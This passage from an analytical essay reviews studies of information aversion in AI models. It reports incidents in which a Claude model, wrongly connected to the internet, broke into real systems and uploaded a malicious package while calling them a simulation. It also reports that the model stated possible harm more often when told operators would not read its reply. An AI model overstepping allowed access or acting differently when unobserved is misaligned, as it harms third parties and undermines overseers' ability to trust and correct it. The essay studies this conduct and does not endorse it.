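Experiments on how models gather information have found them more likely to read too much than too little. Zhang (2026) tested five models in 60 small fictional worlds, over 20,520 episodes, in *Seen Is Set in Stone*. In each episode, a model could read records and then travel back in time once to make a change. Reading was harmless under one rule, but under the other, whatever the model had read stayed true, so reading the wrong record could block the change it needed.

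In one world, a dance goes ahead only if a dragon's head was on the van, and the head is left behind 70% of the time. The model can go back and load it, unless it has seen a photo of the head still in the hall. Looking at the photo first therefore lowers the model's chance of success from 100% to 30%.

| Model | Read a harmful record | Success where the best policy achieves 91% | Read a record it needed |
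|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 83% |

The harmful records were not free information, because reading them removed an option. The models therefore read records that any maximiser would refuse to read. When every record included a short reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible, harmful reading fell to between 1% and 6% for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. The reminder did not help GPT-4o-mini.

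The harmless rule comes closer to testing whether agents refuse free information. In the worlds with a potentially harmful record, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet gave up less than 0.1 percentage points of success under this rule, although some of these worlds required them to read that record. They did not appear reluctant to read what they needed. Zhang also cites a study in which language models paid for checks that could not change their decision, which is the opposite of information aversion.

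However, models often ignore useful information. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the environments where AI agents were working. In computer terminal tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In everyday tasks with simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of attempts, but used the command in only 0.5%. Without the hidden solutions, it solved only about 40% of these tasks, so using the command could have greatly improved its score.

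This looks like refusing free information, but Wakker's agent refuses deliberately, whereas Engländer and colleagues attribute the behaviour they saw to a lack of curiosity. Some of their results support that explanation. When gpt-oss-120b was allowed to reason more, it used the solution in 37% of terminal runs, up from 11%. Giving agents an extra editing tool made them less likely to investigate a solution they had found, perhaps because they fell back on familiar routines. A deliberate wish to stay ignorant would not obviously depend on the editing tool.

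No published study appears to test whether the models that violate independence are also the ones that refuse free information. One could test this by offering a model the first Allais choice and then news about its ticket. An agent like the cautious one would refuse to hear whether the ticket is one of the first eleven, but would want to know the exact number. In the second Allais choice, it would be indifferent to the news about the first eleven. The exact number and the second choice are controls for a general suspicion of free offers. A model with that suspicion would refuse the exact number as well, and most of the models examined in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) rejected or undervalued free options that were strictly better than the alternative.

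### Evidence that models received but discounted

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents that might seem to show information aversion in practice. In all four, its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation.

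The model had plenty of evidence that it was not in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It treated some signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

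The model discounted evidence it had already received, which is different from refusing to receive it. Good's theorem assumes that an agent updates its beliefs correctly, and the model did not. This failure doesn't show that the model violates independence or that it would turn down information. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes another case of discounting, in which models asked to weigh a person's report sometimes treated it as worthless. In one comparison, they did so 46% of the time when the prompt described the person as Black and 9% of the time when it described the person as white.

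Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. This is closer to avoiding information, but carelessness explains it equally well. In another of the incidents, an internal research model did run such tests and thought about them at length, which an agent trying to stay ignorant would not do. It then misread the results, counting 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66%.

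Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts are also evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 wished to stay ignorant. Wakker's agent avoids news because it would change what she does. When Anthropic added stronger signs of reality just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took the harmful step about 45% of the time, the same as without the added signs, so ignoring them would have made little difference to what it did. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

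The model was much more likely to follow an instruction it had just received. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a similar momentum affected how the model interpreted evidence. If so, overseers who want a system to act on a correction need to consider how clear and recent the correction is, as well as whether the system is willing to receive it.

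Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect small. The effect concerns what overseers learn about the model rather than what the model learns, so even a model that never refused free information could show it.
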